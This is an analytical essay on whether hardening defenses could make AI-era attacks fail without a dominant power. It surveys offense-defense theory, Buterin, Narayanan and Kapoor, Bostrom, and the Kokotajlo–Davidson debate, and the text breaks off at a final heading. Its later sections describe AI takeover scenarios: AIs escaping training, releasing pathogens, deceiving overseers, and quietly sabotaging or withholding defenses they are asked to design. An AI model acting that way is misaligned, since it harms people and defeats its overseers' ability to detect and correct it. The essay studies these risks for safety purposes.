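# Defense-dominant equilibria: could hardening the world make AI-era attacks fail for good, with no one in charge?

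## What a defense-dominant world would be

A defense-dominant world is one in which serious attacks reliably fail, even when the attacker is well funded and has technology as good as the defender's. The idea comes from the study of war, where scholars have long asked whether it is easier to take ground or to hold it. Writers concerned with advanced AI have taken it up because they expect AI to give many more people the means to do great harm, for example by breaking into hospital networks or designing a pathogen. They want to know whether societies can become so hard to hurt that it matters much less who has those means.

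Software offers the clearest example so far. In April 2026 Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, announced Claude Mythos Preview, an AI model so good at hacking that the company withheld it from the public. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Six Reasons Claude Mythos Is an Inflection Point for AI and Global Security* points out that finding a zero-day, a software flaw known to an attacker but not to the defender, used to take rare specialists. Anthropic engineers with no security training could ask the model in the evening for a way to run code on a distant machine and have a working attack the next morning. Withholding one model does not keep this skill from the public. Schneier on Security's *Mythos and Cybersecurity* (2026) reports that the security company Aisle replicated many of Anthropic's published examples with smaller, cheaper, public models. This is weaker evidence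 than it sounds, because finding a flaw is easier when you already know of it, but it suggests that any one company's lead is short.

If such abilities keep spreading, safety seems to require one of two things. The first is a decisive actor, meaning a state, company, coalition or AI strong enough to stop everyone else from doing catastrophic harm. A teacher has this role in a room of five-year-olds. She can end any fight, and the children have to hope that she is fair. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis points toward this option. It holds that some level of technology makes ruin very likely unless policing and global governance become far stronger.

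The other is hardening, which means changing the target so that attacks fail. A shopkeeper who fits a steel shutter hardens the shop. A camera helps find thieves, the threat of prosecution deters them, and a town ban on crowbars disarms them, but none of these makes the window harder to break.

### The offense-defense balance

How far hardening can go depends on what attack and defense cost. *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?* (Garfinkel and Dafoe, 2019) starts from two ways the political scientist Robert Jervis described the relative ease of offense and defense. The first compares the effect of money spent on attack with that of money spent on defense. If a burglar needs a $300 cutter to defeat a $100 lock, the balance is 3 to 1 in the household's favor. The second is the advantage of moving first. Two street traders who want the same corner each gain by arriving first, whatever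 they have spent on their stalls.

Most later work has kept only the cost sense. *What Is the Offense-Defense Balance and How Can We Measure It?* (Glaser and Kaufmann, 1998) defines the balance as the ratio of the cost of the forces an attacker needs to take territory to the cost of the forces the defender has deployed. More generally, the offense-defense balance is how much an attacker must spend, relative to the defender, to reach a given chance or degree of success. This definition also fits hacking and disease. The cost sense is the one that matters for hardening, because hardening changes the attacker's costs but does not determine who moves first.

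The balance between offense and defense differs from one attack to another. The Course Correct's *You Don't Understand the Offense-Defense Balance, Pt 1* illustrates this with an invented country, Countryland, that wants land from its mountainous neighbor, Nationplace. Seizing half the territory costs Countryland three times what it costs Nationplace to prevent it, but seizing all of it might cost only as much as preventing it, because Nationplace has too few people to defend every valley. A claim that "defense has the advantage" therefore needs to specify the kind of attack, the goal and the actors.

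A favorable ratio also doesn't guarantee safety. If an attacker must always spend $3 to overcome each $1 of defense, one with $4 million still beats a defender with $1 million, and a hostile state can outspend a hospital by a much larger factor. The term "defense-dominant" therefore sets a stricter standard, that attacks in a domain reliably fail even if the attacker is well funded and has comparable technology.

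The ratio can also change as both sides spend more. Garfinkel and Dafoe imagine a defender building a wall along a border. Half a wall does little because the attacker can go around it, so a complete wall is worth much more than twice as much as half of one. France's Maginot Line left the Belgian frontier uncovered, and Germany exploited the gap in its successful attack in the Second World War. In Garfinkel and Dafoe's formal model, which builds on the wall example, rising investment on both sides helps the attacker at first and the defender later. The border in this example is the attack surface, meaning all the points at which an attacker can strike. A house's attack surface includes the doors, the windows, the chimney and the neighbor who keeps the spare key.

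The hope for a defended world also assumes symmetric access, meaning that attackers and defenders have AI of about the same ability at about the same time. This assumption matters because a defense that works only while the defender has better AI needs somebody to guard that lead, and whoever does so begins to look like a decisive actor.

### When a defended state counts as an end state

People who say that defense will win may mean that defenses beat attacks today, that they will keep doing so at every later level of technology, or that a defended world is stable because nobody in it has a reason to act differently. Much of the disagreement comes from confusing these claims.

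A defense that works today can fail once attackers get better tools. A lock that nobody in town can pick stops protecting anyone once an automatic pick goes on sale for $40. The entrepreneur Steve Blank raises this objection about software in *Anthropic Mythos* (2026). He argues that a one-time defensive effort might stop a sudden attack, but that there is no stable equilibrium to return to when AI attack tools keep improving exponentially, so defenders have to raise their spending as fast as the offense grows.

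Others expect a settled state eventually but worry about the transition. *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* forecasts that defenders will gain the upper hand in the long term, after a tricky transition, because easier discovery of flaws leads to more secure systems. Dan Lahav, who runs the AI security company Irregular, warns in *The End-State Fallacy* against judging the next few years by the long-run equilibrium. Lahav holds that AI is currently scaling offensive capability faster than defensive capacity. These two views are compatible, but both conflict with Blank's if the growth he describes never levels off. Garfinkel and Dafoe offer a condition that would help settle the question for software: defenders win decisively if their tools find large majorities of the flaws in their systems, and find them faster than new ones are introduced.

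Even if that condition holds, somebody still has to run the tools and pay for them, and support may fade once attacks are rare, just as voters may cut the fire brigade when there are few fires. Stability depends on incentives, and a world can be stable without good defenses. Two nuclear powers may stay at peace for decades because each fears reprisal, although neither could stop the other's missiles. A defense-dominant equilibrium is an end state in which defenses hold at every later level of technology and no one has a reason to abandon them or push past them.

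Some argue that markets and budgets produce such a balance by themselves. *A Theory of Equilibrium in the Offense-Defense Balance* presents one version of this argument. Suppose $10,000 of drones can destroy a $10 billion aircraft carrier. The navy will buy any countermeasure that costs less than $10 billion, so the more valuable the things an invention threatens, the more their owners can afford to spend on neutralizing it. The paper also presents the objection that this assumes what it needs to prove, that countermeasures stay cheap relative to the new weapon. The objection seems right, because the carrier's value limits what the navy would pay but doesn't guarantee that any countermeasure within that limit works. Even if one does, spending can settle at a level at which many attacks still succeed.

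*The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy* gives a reason to want the strong version. It models two states that choose how heavily to arm and whether to attack. They do best when defense has a large advantage, because attacking is difficult and a small arsenal is enough to deter it. As offense gains, their welfare falls and then partly recovers, so they do worst somewhere in the middle. On this model, a world that moves part of the way from offense toward defense could be worse off for a time. We can infer little from this about terrorist groups or a rogue AI, because two states weighing costs are a poor stand-in for them. But the result is a reason not to assume that partial hardening brings a proportional benefit.

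### Four conditions

Hardening can end the danger only if defenses stop even the best-equipped attacker, defenses cover every domain that can cause a catastrophe, people maintain those defenses, and the danger is one that defenses can stop.

Ordinary security aims at the average attacker. A bicycle lock is good enough if it sends the thief to the next bicycle. Defenses against catastrophe have to stop more than the average attacker, since one success may be too many, and Blank argues that AI is making the methods of hostile states available to people with no expertise. People disagree about how strong an attacker to plan for. When the AI researcher Andrew Critch (2022), in *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*, imagined an internet that had become "way more secure," Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on the dangers of AI, asked what that meant and whether it included security against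 attacks like Rowhammer, which flips bits in a computer's memory chips and so can compromise a machine even if its software is correct. Another commenter replied that engineers can already build machines that are effectively impossible to hack, with code that nobody can modify, no programs from outside, very few inputs, and duplicate hardware to catch faults. A third participant doubted that this helps with a system that has to watch the whole internet for dangerous AI, because it must take in a huge number of inputs and accept regular updates. The exchange suggests that simple, closed machines may become secure against the best attackers well before the open, general-purpose ones that most people use.

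Coverage matters because extra defenses help in some arrangements and not in others. Suppose an attack has to pass three layers that fail independently, and each stops nine attempts in ten. One attempt in a thousand gets through. Now suppose an attacker can try three separate domains, say software, biology and weapons systems, and each independently has a nine-in-ten chance of holding. The chance that at least one gives way is about 27 percent. In *AI Offense Defense Balance in a Multipolar World*, otto.barten and Martin (2025) favor layered defenses but warn that an attacker's victory in any single domain sufficient for a takeover can break the whole framework.

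Strengthening one domain can even weaken another. Later in the Countryland story, the country walls itself off from both neighbors. One of them, Stateground, has a secret stock of contagious pathogens that it has never used for fear that the disease would spread back across the border. The wall removes that fear. The Course Correct puts the defense-to-offense balance after the wall at 3 to 1 with Nationplace and 1 to 50 with Stateground. It averages the two to about 1 to 4, though it notes that there is no settled way to combine such numbers. If one breach is enough for catastrophe, the relevant figure is 1 to 50 rather than the average.

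Defenses also need upkeep, just as a smoke detector protects a house only as long as someone changes the battery. Whether the cost of upkeep stays steady or rises endlessly, as Blank predicts, matters a great deal, because a society can pay a steady cost indefinitely.

Finally, some dangers are not attacks. Otto Barten and Sammy Martin consider an AI that gains power through manipulation without breaking any laws; a defensive AI working as a police force would have no grounds to stop it. They add that some owners may want their AI to take over, in which case the people closest to the system will help it.

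### A decisive intervention, or delay

A decisive intervention is a move by one actor that would make the world safe. Yudkowsky and others who write about the dangers of AI call this a pivotal act. The standard example, which comes from Yudkowsky, is using a powerful AI to destroy all the world's GPUs, the chips on which companies train AI, so that nobody can build a dangerous successor. Critch objects that a laboratory with such a plan frightens its rivals into racing to act first. He prefers that many states and companies each do part of the work. His example is an "AI immune system" that combines a much more secure internet with a network of electromagnetic pulse emitters to shut down any equipment that appears to be running rogue AI. Yudkowsky asked who would run the emitters and what would happen to countries that refused monitoring. His questions point to a difference between the two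 parts of the system. Securing the internet is hardening, which many actors can do without any of them gaining power over the rest. The emitters disarm attackers, which requires surveillance and someone with authority to fire, so even a network built by many actors could end up as a decisive actor.

Delay, by contrast, postpones an attack and leaves the target as it was. Anthropic combined delay with hardening in April 2026. It withheld Mythos Preview from the public but, according to Just Security's *Too Dangerous to Deploy*, gave about 50 industry partners access so they could strengthen their defenses against future AI-enabled hacking. A leaked company post, quoted in Platformer's *Why Anthropic’s new model has cybersecurity experts rattled*, had warned of a coming wave of models that would exploit flaws faster than defenders could respond, so the company evidently did not expect its restriction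 to hold off the danger for long. The delay helped only to the extent that people used it to make repairs, and Blank expects the smaller organizations outside such programs to stay unpatched for years. A delay with no endpoint has to keep succeeding forever. otto.barten and Martin hope that AI used for defense could reduce the need for such pauses. Seth Herd replied in a comment on their essay that their defenses would work against AI of roughly human ability but fail against a superintelligence that could invent and plan better than any human, so they would be a stopgap lasting "months to years." In his view, hardening is itself a form of delay. Supporters of hardening can reply that no amount of intelligence lets an attacker exploit a flaw that no longer exists, but that reply works only for targets where someone has found and fixed every weak point.

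## The case that defenders can win without a leading power

Vitalik Buterin, who created the Ethereum blockchain, gives the fullest reply to the charge that hardening is only a delay. In a 2024 interview with 80,000 Hours, he put the chance that AI leads to an outcome as bad as human extinction at 8 or 9 percent. But he also fears the usual remedy, which is to give one organization enough power to keep everyone safe. He said this may create a world government that nobody can escape.

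Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, also want to defend the world without putting anyone in charge of it, but they start from very different assumptions. They think AI will be an ordinary technology and that superintelligence, as usually described, is incoherent.

### Buterin's program

Buterin introduced his program, d/acc, in *My techno-optimism* (2023). The "acc" stands for acceleration, and the "d" for defense, decentralization, democracy and "differential," which means speeding up some technologies more than others. He wants people to build things that make defense easier without giving a central authority more power.

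He divides defense into four kinds. Physical defense includes missile shields, but he thinks the most underrated part is infrastructure that keeps working when supply lines break, because he expects broken supply chains to cause most of the deaths in a nuclear war. Biological defense means clean indoor air, early detection of outbreaks and vaccines that local laboratories can make. Cyber defense protects computers against attacks where everyone can agree who the attacker is, such as a thief emptying a digital wallet. Information defense deals with cases where reasonable people may disagree about who the attacker is, such as a misleading post. One of his examples is Community Notes, a feature of X (formerly Twitter) that favors corrections approved by users across the political spectrum.

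Buterin cites cryptocurrency as a sign that cyber defense already works better than people think. Anyone able to hack the owners' wallets could anonymously steal hundreds of billions of dollars, yet most of it had stayed unstolen for over a decade when he wrote. This is decent evidence, because the prize is enormous and the thief would be hard to catch. But people guard their savings more carefully than a hospital guards its scheduling system, and that decade ended before AI could write working attacks overnight.

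Buterin thinks free societies do best where attacking is hard. He credits mountains with part of the survival of Switzerland, which leaves a lot of power to its provinces, and of Zomia, the highlands of Southeast Asia where some peoples long lived without a state. He contrasts both with the open steppes of Eurasia. His reason is that groups find it much harder to agree on punishing harm than on rewarding good work. He once proposed that a fund for public projects let people pay to take money away from projects they thought harmful, and many users hated it. Good defenses reduce the need for groups to decide what to punish. But two mountainous regions aren't enough to establish a general rule, and Buterin notes that local strongmen may steal and oppress where a distant ruler can't reach.

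Buterin (2025), in *d/acc*, argues that dropping any part of the program is risky. Those who spread technology widely but neglect defense may avoid one dictator, but as long as attacking is easier than defending, they risk a catastrophe or a protector who steps in and never leaves. Those who want defense but accept central control overlook how often central authorities cause the danger. In the case of Covid, he suspects that government-funded research may have started the pandemic, which remains disputed, and he faults the World Health Organization for taking years to acknowledge that the virus spreads through the air. Those who would rather slow technology down give up large benefits and fall behind anyone who cheats. He grants that restraint has worked so far for nuclear weapons, but he doesn't think it can work forever.

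The criticism Buterin found most compelling came from people who work on AI safety. They argued that if strong AI is three years away and superintelligence comes three years later, there won't be time to rebuild the world's software and ventilation. Buterin proposed two ways to buy time. The first is legal liability, including for the owners of equipment that an AI hijacks. The second, if liability proved too weak, is a pause built into hardware. Industrial AI chips would stop running unless three international bodies all signed an approval each week, and each approval would cover every chip or none. In an emergency, the pause could cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99 percent for a year or two.

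He calls both measures temporary stopgaps because he expects a laptop to match what a supercomputer could do about five years earlier. He accepts that delay alone fails and wants it only to give people time for hardening. The pause still fits awkwardly with his politics. Any one of the three bodies could halt nearly all advanced AI by refusing to sign. None of them could exempt anyone it favored, but together they would come close to being a decisive actor.

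### When both sides have powerful AI

In April 2025 Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and others published *AI 2027*, a scenario about the arrival of superhuman AI. In one of its endings, an AI called Consensus-1 kills almost everyone in 2030. It releases a dozen biological weapons in major cities, which infect people silently, and then triggers them with a chemical spray. Drones hunt down most of the survivors.

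Buterin (2025), in *My response to AI 2027*, objects that the AI 2027 scenario gives the leading AI godlike powers while everyone else's defenses stay roughly where they are. Yet even on the path to its catastrophic ending, the scenario has cures for cancer and aging by 2029, so people in it could presumably also filter pathogens from their air.

He then imagines the same attack in a world where the defenders have improved too. Filters and ultraviolet lamps slow the spread of disease, and cheap tests tell people within hours that they are infected. He roughly estimates that such measures, together with stronger immune systems, could cut the spread of airborne diseases ten- to twentyfold. Machines that read unfamiliar genetic sequences in the environment make it hard for a silent pathogen to spread worldwide unnoticed. He expects all this to be feasible under the scenario's own assumptions.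 If the strongest AI can cover fields and forests with factories by 2030, the second-strongest can install lamps and sensors in buildings by then.

These measures don't cover mosquito-sized drones or mirror life (organisms built from mirror images of the molecules in natural life). Buterin sets both aside, and he thinks neither could bring the sudden, clean victory that Kokotajlo and his coauthors describe.

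Buterin's argument exposes a tension in the scenario, but it doesn't show that defense would dominate. He agrees that a biological war against an AI would be extremely dangerous and that humans would be far from a clean victory. He argues only that an AI that already holds a powerful position has a lot to lose, so a high chance of even partial failure may be enough to deter it from attacking.

Whether partial defenses deter an attacker depends heavily on its situation. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an AI values complete victory at 100, a failed attack at 0, and the status quo at 90. It gains by attacking only if its chance of complete victory is above 90 percent. But if it expects its rivals to shut it down next month, so that waiting is worth only 20, any chance above 20 percent is enough. Partial defenses can therefore deter an AI that is content with the status quo, but may fail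 against one that expects to be shut down, or against a terrorist group that would count a partial success as a triumph.

### What Buterin's case requires

Buterin says these defenses would protect only small groups of enthusiasts unless three conditions hold. The first is that local authorities, whether human or AI, are in charge of physical security and the attacker does not control all of them. He thinks this condition may or may not hold, since governments might all hand the work to one contractor, such as the American data company Palantir, or might build on local and open-source technology.

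The second condition is that the attacker can't hack every country's or city's defenses at once. Buterin is optimistic about this because he thinks developers will eventually find the bugs in critical code before they release it. He admits that most experts are less hopeful, and that an attacker who had the only superintelligent bug finder would find many flaws in the short term.

The third is that the attacker doesn't control information so completely that nobody wants to prepare. He proposes a less uniform media landscape and personal AI systems that warn their owners of manipulation. If time is short, he would start with politicians, civil servants and other key decision-makers.

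The conditions depend on each other. If a hundred cities with separate police forces all buy their drone defenses from the same supplier, one flaw may disable every city's defenses. Local control helps only if the cities also use different equipment, which usually costs more.

Buterin concludes from this that defenders should "armor the sheep" more and "hunt down all the wolves" less. Finding and stopping every attacker takes universal surveillance and somebody powerful enough to run it. If one state had that power, it would frighten its rivals, and a powerful AI could seize the surveillance system and use it to attack. Armor is harder to turn against its owner. A stolen deadbolt is much less useful to a burglar than control of a town's cameras, which would show when everyone is out.

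All of this requires other AIs to stay fairly close to the leader, and Buterin has given reasons to doubt that they will. He told 80,000 Hours that under steady exponential growth, a 20 percent lead is still 20 percent after both AIs have doubled ten times. But if growth speeds up as an AI becomes more capable, the lead widens. If progress comes from one sudden discovery, whoever makes it first might take over everything.

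In *My techno-optimism*, Vitalik Buterin had already called a balance among many superintelligent AIs inherently unstable. He drew on his experience with Ethereum, whose community tries to keep any one program from running more than half of the network. The share run by Prysm, the largest program, fell from above 70 percent to under 45, but only because people worked to reduce it. Once AIs are more powerful than people, he wrote, nothing can push them back into balance.

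In his 2025 essay, Buterin argues that defense is unrealistic precisely when one actor gets far ahead and nobody else keeps up. He therefore opposes an American race to beat China and wants AI to spread widely, though he wouldn't speed up the most advanced AI just because its makers publish it. The defenders he describes can win without a leading power, but they would probably lose if one attacked them, so somebody has to prevent a runaway lead before the defenses are ready.

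He concedes that his arguments are speculative, warns against acting as if they were nearly certain, and says they become more compelling if superhuman AI takes longer to arrive. He still wants to slow superintelligence down, preferably through a treaty on the most advanced hardware, because ten years to prepare are safer than three and thirty are safer than ten. Kokotajlo and others dispute his reply, but there is little disagreement about the value of more time.

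### Resilience with ordinary AI

Narayanan and Kapoor's case doesn't depend on superintelligent defenders. In the Knight Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they compare AI to electricity and the internet, and expect it to spread slowly too. Factories took nearly 40 years to benefit much from electric power, because their owners first had to redesign buildings and jobs around it. In August 2024, 40 percent of American adults used generative AI, but it was used in only 0.5 to 3.5 percent of working hours.

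Slow adoption also makes them less worried about AI escaping control. They expect an organization to test a system on small jobs before giving it important ones. If a robot sent to fetch paperclips as fast as possible tries to steal them, its owner will shut it down long before anyone lets it run a factory. They grant that an AI might behave well until it has power, but they regard such deception as an engineering problem and expect better AI to also help people detect it. And they don't think AI is, in any useful sense, more intelligent than people who use AI.

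This reasoning doesn't cover deliberate attacks. A criminal gang can use a new model the day it comes out, while a hospital may need a budget, a supplier and a free weekend for testing. Slow adoption therefore hurts defenders more than attackers. The Knight Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026), a reply by the same two authors to the journalist Derek Thompson, makes this distinction. It bases its argument about jobs on slow adoption, but its argument about misuse on the offense-defense balance and what people do to improve it.

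Narayanan and Kapoor want the main defenses to be near the target, because the information given to an AI model often doesn't show what its work is for. A request for a persuasive email can look the same whether the user is selling shoes or trying to steal passwords. Email filters and secure browsers can stop the theft regardless of who wrote the message. Against biological attacks, they propose better screening of orders for synthetic DNA and closer tracking of dangerous materials, since an attacker with good instructions still needs supplies, equipment and practical skill.

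Their main historical evidence comes from software. For years, anyone has been able to download fuzzers, programs that feed software odd inputs until something breaks. Fuzzers find flaws on a scale no human can match, yet they became mainly defensive tools, partly because defenders have deeper access to their own systems. The precedent is encouraging but imperfect, because someone with rare skills still has to turn the flaws a fuzzer finds into attacks. Claude Mythos Preview both found flaws and turned them into attacks for people without those skills. Narayanan and Kapoor also recall that 15-year-olds could bring down leading shopping sites during the earlier transition, and they expect schools, hospitals and power grids to be at real risk this time.

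They reject the alternative, nonproliferation, which would limit how many actors can get powerful AI. Nuclear controls work as well as they do because a bomb needs enriched uranium, which is hard to get. AI has no equivalent bottleneck, and they estimate that publicly available models trail the best ones by a few months at most. A government that wanted to keep dangerous abilities scarce would have to control more and more of what people can publish, and a single cheaper way of training models could undo the effort. They accept mild measures that give defenders some extra time, such as testing models before release.

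Narayanan and Kapoor instead propose resilience, the capacity of a system to deal with harm, which includes both hardening and recovery after an attack succeeds. *AI as Normal Technology* adopts a definition from Marchant and Stevens under which resilience doesn't necessarily aim at a stable equilibrium. A town on a floodplain, for example, can raise its houses and keep boats ready without expecting the river to stop flooding. So even if Narayanan and Kapoor are right, the world may cope with attacks indefinitely without ever reaching the point where attacks reliably fail.

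Much of this depends on governments. Resilience takes legislation, funding, early warning and cooperation among many agencies, and the two authors say the American federal government is not known for doing these things well. When they wrote, it had taken no concrete action even on auditing and transparency, which people on both sides of the debate support. They argue that resilience would still be far less burdensome than strict nonproliferation, but they don't estimate the burden of either.

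### Where the two cases part

Both cases favor wide access to powerful AI, but their biggest practical difference is over whether it would help or hurt if a superintelligence arrived. Narayanan and Kapoor warn that open models, competition and multiple regulators could make a superintelligence harder to control, so they recommend such policies cautiously, with readiness to change course. Buterin recommends wide access partly because a superintelligence may come, and he wants other AIs to be close enough in capability to resist it.

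They also disagree about slowing AI down. Buterin would welcome a hardware treaty that restrains everyone equally, while Narayanan and Kapoor expect lasting restrictions to concentrate power and distract from better defenses.

They also differ on military AI. Buterin considers armed forces and the companies close to them the main source of risk, and he fears they will exempt themselves from any treaty. Narayanan and Kapoor leave military AI out of their analysis because so much of it is secret and its dynamics are different. Their evidence about worms and teenage hackers may show that societies can cope with criminals, but a defense-dominant world would also have to withstand a state that spends billions on breaking in.

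## The case that defense cannot end the danger

The case that defenders can win depends on every serious attack having a defense that people can invent, afford and install in time. Some critics think certain attacks may have no defense. Others think the defenses are possible but that nobody trustworthy will build them before the attack comes.

### The vulnerable world hypothesis

Bostrom, in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most so far have been white, meaning beneficial, and some gray, meaning harmful or mixed. Nobody has yet drawn a black ball, a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. Bostrom credits this to luck rather than careful policy. People can't put a drawn ball back, because they can't uninvent a technology.

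Bostrom's main example is an imaginary history in which a nuclear bomb needs no scarce uranium, and anyone can cause a nuclear explosion by sending a current through a piece of metal between two sheets of glass. The physicist Leo Szilard, who thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933, would have wanted to keep this secret. But he couldn't have persuaded his colleagues to stop publishing without telling them why, which would have spread the secret. A government could close its physics departments, but scientists abroad would make the same discovery. It could confiscate glass, but shards would lie around for years. In his optimistic version of this history, people flee the cities and live under constant surveillance.

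Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis holds that if technology keeps developing, it will at some point make the devastation of civilization extremely likely, unless the world leaves what he calls the semi-anarchic default condition. In this condition, states can't reliably stop small groups from breaking the law, and no institution can reliably settle problems between states when their vital security is at stake. People's motives also vary so widely that a few would destroy civilization even at great cost to themselves. Bostrom counts civilization as devastated if at least 15 percent of the world's population dies, or if world GDP falls by more than half for over a decade.

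The bomb made from glass and metal is a Type-1 vulnerability, in which mass destruction becomes too easy for individuals or small groups. What counts as too easy depends on the damage. If five semi-skilled people needed a year to build one small nuclear bomb, most cities would probably survive, but if they could use that year to make a pathogen that kills billions, civilization would probably fall within a few years.

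In a Type-2a vulnerability, powerful states have strong reasons to cause the destruction themselves. During the Cold War, missile submarines were so hard to find that neither superpower could count on destroying the other's arsenal in a first strike. If the submarines had been easy to find, each side might have attacked out of fear that the other was about to. In Bostrom's remaining types, many people each add slightly to a harm, as in a much worse version of global warming (Type-2b), or an accident happens that nobody foresaw (Type-0). Neither type involves an attacker, so defenses against attack do little about them.

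Bostrom considers milder remedies for the Type-1 case and finds them weak. The threat of punishment doesn't stop someone who is ready to die. Reducing the number of people who want to cause mass destruction helps less than it seems to, because nobody knows how many attackers it would take to devastate civilization. Suppose the number needed is between 1 and 100,000, with each power of ten equally likely. Halving the number of attackers then has about a 6 percent chance of making a difference, because it helps only if the number needed lies between the old total and the new one. Bostrom's rough estimate is 5 or 10 percent.

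Under the same assumptions, partial hardening that stops nine attacks in ten would remove only about a fifth of the risk. Some defenses do much better once they pass a threshold. For example, if clean air and quick tests ensure that each infected person infects fewer than one other on average, outbreaks shrink no matter how many people start them.

Bostrom concludes that only two changes would protect the world against black balls in general. One is policing good enough to stop almost anyone who prepares an act of mass destruction. He describes a system in which everybody wears a camera and microphone around the neck, AI monitors the recordings, and officers step in when something looks suspicious. At $140 per person per year, this would cost less than 1 percent of world GDP. The other is global governance strong enough to restrain states, including any state that refuses to police its own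 citizens. Both would have to be ready in advance, since an attack might come with only hours or days of warning.

Bostrom shows that such a technology is conceivable, not that one exists, and he acknowledges this. He calls the hypothesis an open question, though he thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false. A commenter on the essay *enlightenment values in a vulnerable world* points out that critics often misread him as saying the world needs mass surveillance today, when he says it would be necessary given a particular kind of black ball. Bostrom also accepts that a vulnerability closes once people can afford a technology that prevents unacceptable damage. He stipulates that no such technology exists in his example, but with a real weapon people have to find out whether one does.

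This reply supports trying to harden the world, but it doesn't show that hardening would end the danger. To be sure of a defense-dominant equilibrium, we would have to know that no technology still to be invented will, by default, destroy the civilization that invents it, and nobody can know that.

*Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations* (2017) adds a reason to expect a long wait for safety even if every attack has a defense. If living things are open to a million different attacks, and each defense takes a year to develop, people remain exposed for a million years. They must also install each defense everywhere and decide in time to switch it on. This is a strong argument against relying on vaccines and other defenses made for one threat, but a much weaker one against general defenses such as air filters, which don't have to be designed for a particular virus.

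### The weakest domain

Bostrom's argument depends on technologies that may never appear. A second argument concerns domains where people already attack and defend. otto.barten and Martin warned that losing one domain can undo successful defense in all the others, a claim they call the "single domain theorem." It is true almost by definition, since it covers only domains in which victory is enough for a takeover. Its importance therefore depends on whether any such domains exist.

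Their example does not settle this. They imagine an AI that escapes from its training environment, persuades someone to copy it onto a computer connected to a weapon of mass destruction, fires the weapon, and threatens to fire again. This attack has to get past the laboratory's security, a person's judgment and the weapon's controls, so a good defense at any of these points would stop it. They also suggest a pathogen that kills most people after a single release, which is a better example.

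They also estimate who has the advantage in each domain today, and how advanced AI might help either side.

| Domain | Balance today | How AI could help attackers | How AI could help defenders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | Strongly favors attackers | Rapid design of new pathogens | Rapid detection, countermeasures made in many places |
| Software | Moderately favors attackers | Finding and exploiting flaws, AI that copies itself | Mathematical checks of code, automatic repairs |
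| Information, across society | Unclear, perhaps favors attackers | Propaganda on a huge scale | Fact-checking, detection of manipulation |
| Information, one person | Unclear, depends on context | Arguments aimed at a person's weaknesses | AI advisers that warn of manipulation |
| Physical attack | Depends on context | Better drones, new weapons of mass destruction | Surveillance, rapid response, sturdier infrastructure |
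| Economic positions | Uncertain | Legal and illegal ways to gather resources | Trusted AIs that fill those positions first |

Defenders don't have a clear advantage in any of the six. But otto.barten and Martin call these assessments speculative and don't measure anything. One of them said in a comment that AI helped write parts of the essay. Their conclusion is also milder than the table might suggest. They think the overall balance is uncertain, so people should prepare both for a world where defense wins and for one where it loses.

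They also argue that defenders have to obey laws that attackers ignore. A hostile AI can break into servers, steal money and hire people with it. A private security firm's AI may have few legal options outside its clients' systems. A police AI has to stay within its territory. An army's AI can act abroad, but a foreign government may treat that as an act of war. Giving defensive AIs more legal freedom could itself threaten citizens.

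The law does give defenders some advantages, such as public trust, open access to money and help from the authorities. More importantly, legal limits restrict hardening much less than they restrict hunting attackers. A hospital needs nobody's permission to repair its own software or filter its own air. The legal argument is therefore a good reason to doubt plans for a friendly AI to chase a hostile one across the internet, but only a weak reason to doubt that people can protect their own buildings and computers.

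### A rival six months behind

Kokotajlo (2025), in *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, answered Buterin point by point. He agreed that careful preparation could foil any particular attack, including a biological one, if a rival company had a friendly superintelligence. He also said that a real conflict would probably be messier than the clean victory in his scenario.

He doubts such a rival will exist. He expects the leading companies to absorb their competitors, join with them or drive them out of business. He thinks even a rival only six months behind would probably lose, because the stronger AI could think of an attack the weaker one had missed, or sabotage its defenses. He would be more hopeful if several American companies stayed within three months of the leader. But at least one of them would need an aligned AI, meaning one that really has the goals its makers intended, and he expects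 aligning an AI to set a company back by more than three months.

The AI researcher Tom Davidson replied that a six-month lead matters less than this, because building physical infrastructure and taking over the world would both take years. If the leading AI needs three years to build the factories and robots for its attack, a rival six months behind will reach the leader's starting ability two and a half years before the attack is ready. This is a good answer to attacks that need a lot of hardware, but a poor one to hacking or a pathogen, which need much less. Construction also slows defenders, who have to put filters in millions of buildings.

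Kokotajlo also thinks surviving the first attack is not enough. France might protect its power grid from a superintelligent hacker and still lose to an army of robots built in the United States and China. Lukas Finnveden, another participant, suggested that a government could buy military AI from several companies so that no single AI commands every unit. Kokotajlo agreed that the United States could do this but predicted that it wouldn't. He argued that doing so would make it fall behind China, that its leaders would already have decided their AI was trustworthy, and that the AI would be better than any human lobbyist at keeping them convinced.

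### Defenses built by the AIs they must stop

Even a government that wants strong defenses may have to ask a hostile AI to design them. In Kokotajlo's scenario, AIs do nearly all the advanced engineering by 2029. If they plan to take over, they have a strong reason to leave out the defenses that would stop them. Buterin expects people in such a world to wear devices that protect them from any infection. Kokotajlo replied that the only AIs able to develop the devices would make sure the devices failed when people needed them.

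Davidson asked whether AIs could withhold defensive ideas without being caught. Researchers might notice that an AI had withheld an idea it should have had and train it to stop, which might even remove its hostile goals. He proposed a test in which the company asks its AI for the 50 most promising defensive projects and separately asks human experts for 50. If the experts come up with a great idea that the AI missed, the company has reason to suspect the AI.

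Kokotajlo thinks the absence of an idea rarely convinces anyone of bad intentions. He argues that if OpenAI's leaders cared a lot about preventing a concentration of power, they would be pioneering better corporate governance and lobbying to make it compulsory for every company. He says they aren't, yet most people don't take this as proof of bad intentions, because there is no agreement that the company should obviously be doing these things. In the same way, hostile AIs could run many impressive defensive projects and neglect only those that would work.

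Finnveden objected that a company has a lot of power over its own AI, while a few nonprofits have little influence over OpenAI. He thought the company was more like the American government and most of civil society pressing OpenAI together, which would have a substantial effect. Kokotajlo conceded that things would be different if the whole company distrusted its AI. He had been imagining that a few junior employees have doubts, while the leaders trust the AI and worry about competitors and terrorists instead. Davidson admitted that a company probably wouldn't put in the effort his test requires, and that the test might not help much.

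The two sides mostly disagree about whether the people in charge would become suspicious in time. Even suspicious people could not find every problem. Experts can notice that nobody has proposed air filters, but they may miss a subtle flaw in a filter designed by a much smarter engineer. This is a reason to install well-understood defenses before AIs take over the design work.

### Several hostile AIs

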